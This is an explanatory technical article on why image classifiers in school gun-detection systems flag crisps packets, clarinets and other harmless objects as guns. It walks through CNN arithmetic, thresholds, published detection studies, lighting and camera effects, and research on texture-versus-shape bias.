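# Why image classifiers mistake toys, shiny objects and everyday items for guns

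## How an image classifier arrives at the label "gun"

Gun-detection software scans security camera footage for firearms and sometimes reports a harmless object as a gun. In October 2025, a system made by Omnilert raised an alert over a bag of crisps at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. In December, a ZeroEyes system flagged a pupil's clarinet as a weapon and sent Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida into lockdown, according to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025).

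The label in such an alert comes from an image classifier, a model that assigns one label from a fixed list to an image or to a crop of an image. For more than a decade the standard kind has been the convolutional network (CNN), which builds up features by sliding small learned filters over an image, layer after layer. Omnilert and ZeroEyes sell proprietary software, so the steps are easier to follow in a published system. *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* describes a pistol alarm that Olmos, Tabik and Herrera (2017) believed to be the first to use deep CNNs. Its network, VGG-16, is old, and current products may well use others, but its arithmetic is clear.

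### From pixels to feature maps

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. The standard version of VGG-16 takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so its input is 150,528 numbers, none of which represents metal, a trigger or danger.

The network's basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small block of weights, in VGG-16 three pixels high and three wide. At each position in the picture the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products:

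$$z_k(u,v) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{i=-1}^{1}\sum_{j=-1}^{1} w_k(i,j,c)\; x(u+i,\,v+j,\,c)$$

Here *x*(*u*, *v*, *c*) is the value at row *u* and column *v* in colour channel *c*, *w* holds the weights of filter number *k*, and *b* is a constant for that filter. This operation is usually called a convolution, though mathematicians would call it a cross-correlation. The sums, laid out in the same grid as the picture, form a feature map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. VGG-16 has 64 filters in its first layer, so that layer produces 64 feature maps.

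Suppose the picture is grey, with a single channel, and the filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Over a plain wall, the products sum to 0. At the right edge of a dark pistol barrel (value 20) against a pale wall (value 200), the sum is 3 × (200 − 20) = 540. The same edge of an equally dark phone also gives 540, so the filter's output at this stage does not distinguish the phone from the pistol.

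The network then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). If the wall is to the left of the barrel instead, the filter gives −540 and ReLU turns that into 0, so only a filter with the opposite signs can detect that edge. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU between the layers, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single convolution, and the extra layers would add nothing.

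Pooling then shrinks the maps. VGG-16 divides each map into two-by-two squares of values and keeps only the largest value in each, so a 224 by 224 map becomes 112 by 112. The result often stays the same when an edge moves by one pixel, which is useful because people hold pistols in slightly different places, but pooling also loses some information about exact position.

Later layers apply the same operations to feature maps instead of colours. A filter in the second layer can respond to a combination of edges, such as two parallel lines with a curve joining their ends, and deeper filters can respond to combinations of those combinations. Values in deeper layers also depend on larger parts of the picture. By the last of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, a single value can depend on a patch of 196 by 196 pixels, which is large enough to contain a whole pistol. The network does not necessarily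 use the whole outline.

### From feature maps to a score

After five rounds of pooling, 512 maps of seven by seven values remain. Three fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, convert these 25,088 numbers into one raw score per label. The last of the three computes, for label *k*,

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j v_{kj}\, h_j$$

where the *h* are the outputs of the layer before and the *v* are learned weights. A feature with a positive weight counts towards the label and one with a negative weight counts against it. Because this is a sum, no single feature is compulsory. Strong evidence from a tube end and a dark metallic surface can make up for a trigger guard that is not there.

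The softmax function turns the raw scores into confidence scores between 0 and 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier has only three labels and gives a picture raw scores of 4 for "revolver", 3 for "hair dryer" and 1 for "power drill". The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 77.4, gives confidence scores of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, which add up to 1 before rounding. A one-point lead in raw score therefore makes the confidence score for "revolver" almost three times that for "hair dryer".

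The confidence scores depend only on the gaps between the raw scores. Raw scores of 1, 0 and −2 therefore produce the same three confidence scores as before, although the evidence for every label is weaker. Since the confidence scores must add up to 1, a classifier shown something it has no label for, such as a clarinet, must still divide all of its confidence among labels such as revolver, hair dryer and drill. The resulting scores look like probabilities, but the formula does not take into account how often the classifier is right.

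### Classifiers, detectors and the threshold

A classifier gives one answer for a whole picture, which works well when a revolver fills the frame, as in a catalogue photograph. But a gun seen by a corridor camera may take up a tiny part of the image, and an alarm needs to show where it is. A detector is better suited to this because it finds regions in an image and gives each a label and a score.

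The crudest way to build a gun detector is to run a classifier on many crops of each frame. Olmos and colleagues tried this with crops of 160 by 120 pixels, taken every 60 pixels. A 640 by 360 pixel frame contains 45 such crops, and processing them took 1.5 seconds, too slow for live video.

They had more success with Faster R-CNN, a region-proposal detector. It computes feature maps for the entire image once, and a small second network uses those maps to propose boxes likely to contain an object. For each box, the detector takes the matching piece of the feature maps, converts it to a fixed size and passes it to classifying layers. These return a score for every label, including "background", and a correction to the edges of the box. If several boxes cover the same object, the detector keeps the one with the highest score. The whole process took about 0.19 seconds for an image of 1,000 by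 1,000 pixels.

For a harmless object the critical moment comes after the proposal. A crisp packet is an object, and a box around it is no mistake. But if the detector has only the labels "pistol" and "background", the classifying layers must fit the packet into one or the other, and softmax reduces to

$$p_{\text{pistol}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{pistol}} - s_{\text{background}})}}$$

Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold that a person has chosen, and reports a gun if the score is higher. In their tests on video, Olmos and colleagues used thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, which by the formula above correspond to leads of about 0.85 and 2.2 points in raw score. Raising the threshold removes true reports along with false ones. It might not have helped at Kenwood, where the students' lawsuit alleges that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90 per cent, according to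 IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has ruled on the allegations, and scores from different systems are not on the same scale. But if the figure is right, a slightly higher threshold would not have prevented the alert.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a report of a gun where there is none. A false negative is a real gun that goes unreported. Two ratios describe how a system trades one against the other. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real guns that the system reports:

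$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

where *TP*, *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Olmos and colleagues tested their models on 608 pictures, half of them with a pistol and half without. Two of the results show how far apart precision and recall can lie.

| Model | Pistols reported (TP) | Pistols missed (FN) | False positives (FP) | Gun-free pictures passed (TN) | Precision | Recall |
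|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with 102 labels | 97 | 207 | 6 | 298 | 94.2% | 31.9% |
| Faster R-CNN detector | 304 | 0 | 57 | 247 | 84.2% | 100% |

The classifier's pistol labels were seldom wrong, but it missed two-thirds of the pistols. The detector missed none, but it wrongly reported a pistol in 57 of the 304 gun-free pictures, nearly one in five. (The "zero false positives" given for the detector in the paper's conclusion must be a slip for "zero false negatives".) This is not a clean comparison of the two methods, because the classifier was trained on 200 pictures of pistols and the detector on 3,000.

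The 84 per cent precision cannot be assumed to hold in a school, because precision depends on how common guns are in the images, and half of the test pictures contained one. On seven low-quality YouTube clips, most of them scenes from feature films, the same detector's precision ranged from 53 to 100 per cent and its recall from 11 to 60 per cent. In the clip with perfect precision, it found only 6 of 54 visible pistols.

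### Where the weights and the labels come from

Nobody writes the filters by hand. Training starts with arbitrary weights, runs labelled pictures through the network and measures how bad the answers are. The quantity that Olmos and colleagues minimised is

$$J(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(w; x_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda R(w)$$

Here *f* is the network's output for picture *x* with the current weights *w*, and *y* is the correct label. *L* is the penalty for the difference between the two, averaged over a batch of *N* pictures. The final term discourages very large weights. A common choice for *L* is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. In the three-label example above, the penalty would be 0.35 if the picture showed a revolver and 3.35 if it showed a power drill. The training procedure changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers *J*, and repeats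 this many thousands of times.

A network with more than a hundred million weights needs a great many labelled pictures, and labelled pictures of guns are scarce. Developers therefore usually train it in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a large general collection. In fine-tuning, the developers keep the learned weights, replace the final layer with one for the labels they want, and continue training on a small specialised set. Olmos and colleagues started with a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on their own pictures of guns. They explain that fine-tuning hardly changes the early layers, which respond to edges and colours, while the last layers adapt to the new task. A gun detector's low-level features therefore come mostly from pictures of dogs, birds and household goods.

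The commonly used version of ImageNet has 1,000 labels and 1,281,167 training images, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. Its makers gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and search engines, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check that each one matched its label. ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)* lists all the labels. Each is a synset, or set of synonyms, such as "revolver, six-gun, six-shooter".

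Three of the labels are for guns that a person can carry: revolver, rifle and assault rifle. There is no "pistol" label for semi-automatic handguns. The list includes hair dryer and power drill, which have a barrel and grip arranged like a pistol's, as well as mobile phone, packet, flute and oboe. It does not include clarinet, toy gun or water pistol. The word "toy" appears in "toyshop" and in the names of two dog breeds, the toy terrier and the toy poodle, and the closest label for a single toy is "teddy bear". A classifier with this list therefore has no correct label for a plastic revolver, and may well label it "revolver".

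Fine-tuning can make matters worse in one respect. A new final layer with only the labels "pistol" and "background" removes the labels for hair dryers and drills, which could have lowered the "pistol" score for objects of that shape. Olmos and colleagues found some evidence that extra labels help. Their classifier with two labels produced 11 false positives on the test pictures, while one with 28 labels, trained on the same number of pistol pictures, produced 5. But the second was also trained on over four times as many pictures of other things, and it missed slightly more pistols, so the extra labels may explain only part of the improvement.

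### What separates a pistol from everything else

A photograph of a pistol contains several kinds of cue that a network can use. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines texture by repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and divides shape into the local shape of parts and the global shape of an object's outline. On a pistol, texture is the sheen and grain of the steel, the fine grooves on the slide and the chequered pattern on the grip. Local shape is the round end of the barrel, the loop of the trigger guard, or the corner where the barrel meets the grip. Global shape is the outline of the whole weapon, with one long arm, one short arm at an angle to it, and the loop between them. Cutting the photograph into pieces and shuffling them would destroy the outline but could leave the round barrel end intact on one of the pieces.

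Everything in the image other than the pistol is context, including the hand around the grip, the outstretched arm, the person's clothing and the wall behind them. ImageNet has labels for a few things that tend to appear near guns, such as holsters, bulletproof vests and military uniforms.

Researchers disagree about how much networks rely on texture and how much on shape; Burgert and colleagues emphasise local shape. The training formula favours neither. It contains pictures, labels and penalties, but no definition of a gun. Training strengthens any feature that lowers the penalty by helping to separate pictures labelled "pistol" from the rest, even if that feature has nothing to do with being a pistol.

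Olmos and colleagues ran into this twice. In their first attempt, the class "gun" held nearly 4,000 pictures, including tanks, grenades and rocket launchers as well as handguns, and the resulting classifier produced 191 false positives. They blamed the variety of the class and narrowed it to pistols. The next classifier produced 11 false positives, and they concluded that in most of them it had treated a white background as part of the pistol. This is their interpretation of a handful of errors, not a controlled test, but it is what the formula would lead us to expect, because most of the training pictures had white backgrounds and whiteness was therefore a good clue in that collection.

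The same reasoning applies to hands. Threat-detection systems usually learn from material such as images of people holding guns, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). If hands appear in most gun pictures and few of the others, a closed hand separates the two sets rather well. To guard against this, Olmos and colleagues put pictures of hands holding phones and pens into the background class.

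## Edges, contrast and reflections on shiny surfaces

A pixel value records how much light reached one spot on the camera's sensor. That amount depends on the light source, the surface, the angle between them and the exposure, and these factors cannot be separated from the pixel value alone. Black plastic in strong light and white paper in deep shade can produce the same value. A network therefore cannot detect steel or foil directly. Its first filters mostly compare neighbouring pixels, and a material affects their output only through the pattern of brightness and colour it produces.

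The filter [−1, 0, 1] is a one-row version of the three-by-three edge filter. At each position in a row of pixels, it subtracts the left pixel's value from the right pixel's.

| Scene | Pixel values | Filter output |
|---|---|---|
| Dark barrel on a pale wall | 200, 200, 40, 40, 200, 200 | −160, −160, 160, 160 |
| Dark crease between two highlights on foil | 230, 230, 70, 70, 230, 230 | −160, −160, 160, 160 |

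The outputs match because every value in the second row is 30 higher than in the first, and the subtraction cancels the 30. More generally, adding a constant *c* to every pixel changes a filter's output by *c* times the sum of its weights:

$$\sum_i w_i\,(x_i + c) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i + c\sum_i w_i$$

The weights −1, 0 and 1 sum to zero, so the extra term disappears. ReLU then turns both outputs into 0, 0, 160, 160, while a filter with the opposite signs gives 160, 160, 0, 0. Together, the two filters mark the borders of a dark stripe identically on the wall and on the foil.

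The match holds only for these filters. A filter with weights [1, 1, 1] adds up three neighbours, and its first output is 440 on the first row and 530 on the second, so the first layer as a whole can still pass on a difference between the rows. That difference is unreliable because a brighter lamp on the wall would reverse it.

Training determines how many filters of each kind a network has. According to *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020), researchers have repeatedly found that early layers learn filters tuned to stripes or edges of a particular direction and width. Edge filters dominate in ordinary classifiers because edges help to identify objects. But the network in *Detecting Colorized Images via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) had to tell natural photographs from artificially coloured ones, and almost all of its first-layer filters became sensitive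 to colour, with no apparent direction.

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained one network on event-camera recordings of the ImageNet photographs. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so its recordings emphasise contours. The researchers then trained a second network to reproduce the first one's answers from the ordinary photographs. The second network's filters were smoother than those of a normally trained network, with clear edge and colour-contrast patterns instead of noisy fine-grained ones. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was also much lower, at 53.5 per cent against 73.9, though the event network it had learned from was right less than half the time.

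Two objects that produce the same edge response can be confused, but a deeper filter can still respond to differences in how their edges are arranged. A barrel has two long parallel edges, whereas foil has many short ones pointing in different directions. Some early features also respond to more than simple edges. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes units that respond where a fine pattern gives way to a coarse one, as might happen where crinkled foil meets a smooth sleeve. Whether a particular gun detector uses such differences depends on its training pictures and cannot be determined from the arithmetic of the first layer.

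### Highlights on foil, plastic and steel

Surfaces return light in two ways. *3DReflecNet* (2026), which presents a dataset of reflective, transparent and plain objects for 3D reconstruction, separates the intensity *I* at each point of an image into a diffuse and a specular part:

$$I = I_d + I_s$$

Diffuse light enters the surface and scatters back out, carrying the surface's colour. Specular light bounces straight off, as from a mirror. Where it is strong enough, it shows as a bright spot or streak called a specular highlight.

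The position of a highlight depends on the lamp, the camera and the object. In *Disparity Estimation of Planar Reflective Surfaces Using Specular Reflections*, Kossira, Sippel and colleagues (2026) photographed smooth plastic under a single lamp with nine cameras in a three-by-three grid, and each camera recorded the highlight at a different place on the plastic. They treat the flat surface as a mirror, so the highlight is the image of a virtual lamp as far behind the surface as the real lamp is in front. If the lamp and the camera are equally far from the surface, the highlight lies midway between them, and moving the camera 20 centimetres sideways moves the highlight 10 centimetres. With a fixed corridor camera, the object moves instead. Turning a flat facet by 5 degrees turns the reflected ray by 10 degrees, which can be enough to make a white facet dark in the next frame.

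The angle at which a shiny surface reflects light also explains the straight borders between bright and dark areas. A crumpled crisp packet has many small facets that meet at creases. One facet reflects the lamp into the camera and looks white, while its neighbour reflects the light elsewhere and looks dark, so the border between them follows the crease. On a tube, only a narrow strip is angled to reflect the lamp into the camera, so the highlight is a streak along the tube's length. Polished gun barrels, flutes and metal pens all show this streak. These edges lie inside the object and don't show where it ends or what it is.

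Highlights also erase edges. If a letter on a crisp packet and its background have pixel values of 60 and 180, an edge filter gives 120 at the letter's border. A highlight that adds 230 raises the values to 290 and 410. The camera cannot store anything above 255, so both become 255 and the filter gives 0. The highlight has removed a detail that could identify the packet and added a new edge around the bright area.

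Engineers use these strong borders to locate highlights. Kossira and colleagues apply the Sobel operator, a standard pair of edge filters. Surface texture can also produce a response, so they keep only the pixels where the response exceeds the local average by 1.5 standard deviations. They then discard patches smaller than 10 by 10 pixels and keep only the largest one left, because small irregularities in the plastic cause extra reflections. Finding a highlight therefore takes several rules besides edge detection, even on a flat object under one lamp.

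Brightness is also an unreliable sign of a reflection. *UnReflectAnything* (2025) presents a network that removes highlights from photographs. The network's failures include mistaking white tissue in medical images and bright sky for reflections.

There is some evidence that highlight borders mislead trained networks in segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. In *Towards Object Segmentation Mask Selection Using Specular Reflections*, Kossira, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on shiny objects. They scored each method by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true outlines by the total area the two cover. On real photographs, a version of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, scored 7.78 per cent, while SAM2, a much more general segmentation model, scored 88.76 per cent. When they gave SAM2 the centre of a highlight and asked for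 several candidate outlines, one candidate could be the highlight alone, as if it were a separate object. They attribute this to the sharp changes in brightness. But they did not photograph matte versions of the same objects, so YOLO's low score may have other causes. An object with a wrong outline can also still receive the right label.

### What the camera adds

The camera alters edges in several ways before the image reaches the network, starting with exposure. A longer exposure multiplies the light that the sensor collects. If pixel values rise by a quarter, the barrel's 40 becomes 50 and the wall's 200 becomes 250, so the edge grows from 160 to 200. But two pale areas with values of 210 and 250 would both reach the limit of 255, and the border between them would vanish. When a person stands in front of a bright window, automatic exposure often reduces the exposure to preserve the view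 outside, and whatever the person is holding becomes a dark silhouette with a strong outline and little detail inside it.

Many cameras also sharpen the picture. A common method blurs a copy of it, subtracts the copy from the original and adds part of the difference back:

$$y = x + a\,(x - \text{blur}(x))$$

With *a* = 0.75 and a blur that averages three neighbours, the barrel's row of 200, 200, 40, 40, 200, 200 becomes 200, 240, 0, 0, 240, 200. The edge filter now gives −200, −240, 240 and 200. Sharpening strengthens the real borders, but it also adds a pale line on the wall along each side of the barrel, and each line produces a faint edge of its own. It would do much the same to the crease in the foil, except that the pale lines there would stop at 255, the highest value a pixel can hold.

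Low light weakens real edges and adds false ones. The camera amplifies the weak signal, which also amplifies random differences between pixels. If the pixel values on a plain wall have a standard deviation of 10, the output of the [−1, 0, 1] filter has a standard deviation of about 14, although the wall has no edges. A three-by-three filter reduces this problem because it triples the response to a real vertical edge, from 160 to 480, but raises the noise only to about 24. Longer exposures in dim light also blur moving objects. If the change from 200 to 40 is spread over five pixels, as 200, 160, 120, 80, 40, the strongest response falls from 160 to 80.

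Compression can add edges that are not in the scene. JPEG, the usual format for still photographs, divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and stores fine variation within each block only roughly. Suppose the brightness of a wall rises evenly from 100 to 115 across two blocks. The edge filter gives 2 everywhere. Under very heavy compression, each block may keep little more than its average, about 104 and 112. The filter then gives 0 inside the blocks and 8 where they meet, so the compressed picture has a straight edge that is not on the wall. Video formats also use blocks, though many smooth the boundaries between them afterwards.

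These sums show the direction of each effect, but not how much it changes a pistol score. In a related test, Kihara and colleagues measured the share of its accuracy that a network keeps when they degrade still photographs of all kinds of objects. Their event-trained network kept more than the normally trained one under heavy JPEG compression, but less under heavy pixelation, which replaces the picture with coarse squares. They explain the pixelation result by the event-trained network's greater dependence on continuous contours, which the squares break up. If they are right, how much a camera's degradation of the image harms recognition depends partly on which cues the network has learned to use. They tested neither video compression nor false reports of guns.

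### Colour contrast

A first-layer filter has separate weights for red, green and blue. A filter that weights all three equally detects changes in brightness, while a colour-opponent filter, which gives red and green opposite signs, detects changes from reddish to greenish. For example, a red packet might have red, green and blue values of (200, 40, 40) and the green wall behind it (40, 200, 40). Both add up to 280, so a filter that sums the three channels does not respond to the edge between them. Red minus green is 160 on the packet and −160 on the wall, so a red–green filter gives a response of 320.

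*How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) describes earlier work in which a much simpler statistical method, given only photographs of natural scenes, also produced dark–light, yellow–blue and red–green edge filters. Similar contrasts occur in the visual cortex. These filters seem to result from how colours vary in the world, and learning them does not require labels such as "pistol".

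Gunmetal is nearly grey. With RGB values of, for example, (50, 52, 55) against a white wall at (220, 220, 220), it produces a very strong edge in brightness and almost no edge in colour. A black phone, a black umbrella handle or the body of a clarinet does the same, so in edge contrast gunmetal looks like any other dark, colourless object on a light background.

Parts of a brightly coloured object can also come close to this. In a deep fold that receives a fifth of the light, the red packet's values fall to (40, 8, 8), and the difference between red and green shrinks from 160 to 32. Where a highlight adds 200 to each channel, the values become (255, 240, 240) and the difference is 15. The packet's colour is weakest in its darkest and brightest parts, which are also the parts that look most like polished metal. The rest of the packet is still plainly red, and a network can use that if it has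 learned to treat redness as evidence against a gun.

Some classifiers receive no colour information. Many security cameras switch to infrared light at night and record a single channel. *Distributed Intelligent Video Surveillance for Early Armed Robbery Detection* (2024) describes a weapon detector whose developers converted all their images to greyscale before training it.

### Detectors under changed light

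*Brightness guided preprocessing for automatic cold steel weapon detection in surveillance videos* (Castillo, Tabik and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment on lighting and weapon detection. The researchers chose knives because strong light on a polished blade can blur its shape or make it disappear. They trained a detector called R-FCN, a faster relative of Faster R-CNN, on 1,250 pictures, with objects people hold in a similar way, such as pens and phones, as background.

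The test used twelve videos from one security camera in one room. The same person repeated the same actions at the same distance with a large, medium and small knife, under four lighting conditions. A detection counted as correct only if it overlapped the real knife by more than 70 per cent. Average recall fell from 80.02 per cent in artificial light to 56.66 per cent in the brightest condition.

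One attempted remedy, DaCoLT ("Darkening and Contrast at Learning and Test stages"), darkens training pictures at random by up to 30 per cent. In use, it darkens frames that are too bright and then raises the contrast in each part of the frame separately.

| Lighting | Recall, original | False positives, original | Recall, DaCoLT | False positives, DaCoLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High brightness | 56.66% | 0 | 72.65% | 0 |
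| Medium brightness | 73.13% | 0 | 77.83% | 0 |
| Low brightness | 78.44% | 1 | 78.55% | 0 |
| Artificial light | 80.02% | 7 | 77.21% | 2 |

Most of the gain in bright scenes came from training. Darkening images and adjusting their contrast only in use, not in training, raised recall from 56.66 to 63.19 per cent at the best setting, and darkening by half lowered recall below 56.66 per cent. This makes sense because no later adjustment can restore detail that the camera has clipped, so two neighbouring pixels recorded as 255 are still equal after darkening.

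The study counts against the idea that bright reflections make detectors mistake crisp packets for weapons. In the brightest condition, the detector missed more than two-fifths of the visible knives and reported no false ones. All eight false positives came from the two conditions whose names suggest dimmer light, seven of them under artificial light, and eight are too few to support a theory. Castillo and colleagues changed the lighting of the whole room, so their figures do not separate the effect of reflections on the blade from the camera's response to a bright scene. The 2024 robbery system had a similar problem. Its developers left knives out of their main results because error rates were higher, and they too blamed reflections that made blades disappear.

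Tests with guns have mostly been about darkness. Pravesh and Sahana (2025), in *Robust Firearm Detection in Low-Light Surveillance Conditions Using YOLOv11 with Image Enhancement*, collected 3,107 pictures of firearms and made darker copies by multiplying every pixel value by a factor below 1. A factor of 0.1 reduces a difference of 160 between the pixel values on either side of an edge to 16. They trained a small version of YOLOv11 with and without an enhancement step that brightens dark pictures, smooths out noise and stretches the contrast.

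Precision without enhancement fell from 95.23 per cent in normal pictures to 73.42 per cent in the darkest, which looks like a surge of false reports. But precision also falls when a detector finds fewer real guns. The number of false positives per real gun separates the two effects, and it follows from the published figures:

$$\frac{FP}{TP+FN} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

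| Mean pixel value | Recall | Recall, enhanced | False positives per 100 guns | False positives per 100 guns, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 55 | 90.00% | 92.30% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 20 to 55 | 69.23% | 79.48% | 11.5 | 4.2 |
| 20 or below | 24.39% | 52.44% | 8.8 | 9.8 |

False positives roughly doubled from the brightest group of pictures to the darkest, and missed guns rose from 10 to about 76 per 100. In the darkest group, enhancement recovered many of the missed guns but did not reduce false positives. The test set had only about 466 pictures, so a few could account for the smaller differences.

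An earlier experiment found no consistent increase in false positives. Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues (2020), in *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance*, tested six detectors on 300 frames from YouTube videos of people shooting, and again on darkened copies. The recall of YOLOv3, an older member of the same family, dropped from 59.6 to 49.8 per cent, while its precision barely changed, from 79.4 to 80.4. The frames contained 297 handguns, so these figures imply about 46 false positives before darkening and 36 after. By the same arithmetic, four of the other five detectors also produced slightly fewer, while the team's own detector, which combines posture and appearance, went from about 22 to 27. Darkness makes detectors miss guns, but the two studies' results are inconsistent on whether it also causes more false positives.

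Multiplying pixel values is also a poor way to simulate moving a lamp. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) shows nine adjustments that approximate changes in illumination, including brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. Such adjustments apply to the whole image, so they cannot move a highlight across a crisp packet.

Evidence that reflections cause false reports of guns is mostly circumstantial. Olmos, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues (2021) found in *MULTICAST* that a Faster R-CNN detector kept reporting a drinking glass and a mobile phone as handguns in YouTube videos. Both objects are smooth and often shiny, but people also hold them in the hand, and the study did not test which property caused the errors. One could test this by filming the same phone with a glossy and a matte cover, in the same hand and under the same lamp, and comparing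 the detector's scores.

Their system included a second detector, trained on the same gun pictures, which examined a crop around each of the first detector's detections. It rejected both the glass and the phone. The different thresholds, 0.1 for the first detector and 0.3 for the second, may partly explain the disagreement. Still, any edges the glass and the phone shared with a pistol were not enough to make both detectors report a gun.

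## Texture or shape: which cues networks rely on

A drinking glass and a phone can share edges with a pistol, but whether those edges raise the pistol score depends on how the network's deeper layers combine them. The layers might form a surface pattern, a part such as a tube end, or the outline of a whole object, and each would lead to different mistakes. A network that relied on texture could label crinkled foil as a gun because it shines like steel. One that relied on global shape would not make that mistake, but it could mistake a plastic toy gun for a real one.

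In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another to challenge most researchers' long-held assumption that CNNs recognise objects by shape, building parts out of edges and whole objects out of parts.

### The cue-conflict experiment

The researchers made the pictures with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, and the textures from 48 pictures of surfaces such as elephant skin. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so the "bottle" texture, for example, showed many bottles side by side. Before the researchers combined the source pictures, all four networks in the study classified every one correctly.

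This produced 1,280 pictures in 16 categories: five kinds of animal, five kinds of vehicle and six everyday objects, such as a chair, a bottle and a knife. The knife was the only weapon. Only the 1,200 pictures in which shape and texture disagreed counted towards the result.

Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. A flash of visual noise followed, to cut short any further processing in the brain, and they then had one and a half seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The networks chose from ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the researchers translated each answer into one of the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". They then calculated

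$$\text{shape share} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two *N*s are the numbers of answers that matched the picture's shape and its texture. The shape share was 95.9 per cent for people, 42.9 for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16, the network in the pistol alarm of Olmos and colleagues. For a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top label was "Indian elephant", with a confidence score of 0.64, and no kind of cat was among its top three.

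The formula leaves out the many answers that matched neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran their own ResNet-50 on the same pictures. Its answers matched the texture category 48.4 per cent of the time, the shape category 11.7 per cent and neither 39.9 per cent. The formula gives this network a shape share of 19.5 per cent, even though fewer than half of all its answers matched the texture.

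To test whether the preference for texture came from the network's design or its training, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface patterns no longer helped to identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape share of 81 per cent. Its design was unchanged, so convolution itself does not force a network to prefer texture.

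### Silhouettes, scrambled parts and small patches

Style transfer covers the whole picture with the new texture. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, instead filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object and left the background plain. VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, scored the texture's label above the shape's label for 23 of them and below it for 17. The shape's label scored higher for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

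Baker and colleagues suggest that a network may learn to give less weight to the surfaces of manufactured objects such as hammers and sofas, which come in many materials, than to a leopard's coat, which hardly varies. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, summarises this experiment by stating that the networks classified by texture. That summary is too simple for guns, which are also manufactured.

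VGG-19 also had the correct label among its top five for 20 of 40 plain black silhouettes, and it again did better with manufactured objects, at 13 of 20. When the researchers made the silhouettes white, the total dropped to 7, and when they made them red, to 9. For a red cannon, the correct label dropped out of the top five and "fire engine" entered it. VGG-19 did even worse with line drawings, with the correct label in its top five for only two of a separate set of 40 outlines.

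These results suggested that the network used some information about contours, but not the whole outline. To test this, Baker and colleagues altered six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly. First, they cut each object into parts and rearranged them. The correct label stayed in the network's top five for five of the six, whereas people who saw the rearranged objects for one second named only 23 per cent of them. Second, they kept each object's outline but gave it a sawtooth edge. People still named 92 per cent of these objects, while the network got none right.

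Six pictures are a small sample, and the jagged edge may have looked like fur to the network as well as removing local shape, since the new labels included poodles and curly-coated retrievers. The scrambled silhouettes are stronger evidence because they had no surface pattern to mislead the network, and it still gave them their old labels with the parts in the wrong order.

VGG-19 misclassified the intact silhouette of an electric guitar as a shovel, a hatchet or an assault rifle. Baker and colleagues attribute this to short stretches of curve that the objects share. But a guitar and a rifle both have a long narrow part joined to a broader one, so their overall outlines could also explain the error.

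Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, approached the question from the other side, by building a network that cannot use global shape. Their BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that examines a picture through small square patches. It calculates the evidence for each label in each patch separately and then takes the average:

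$$s_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} e_k(p)$$

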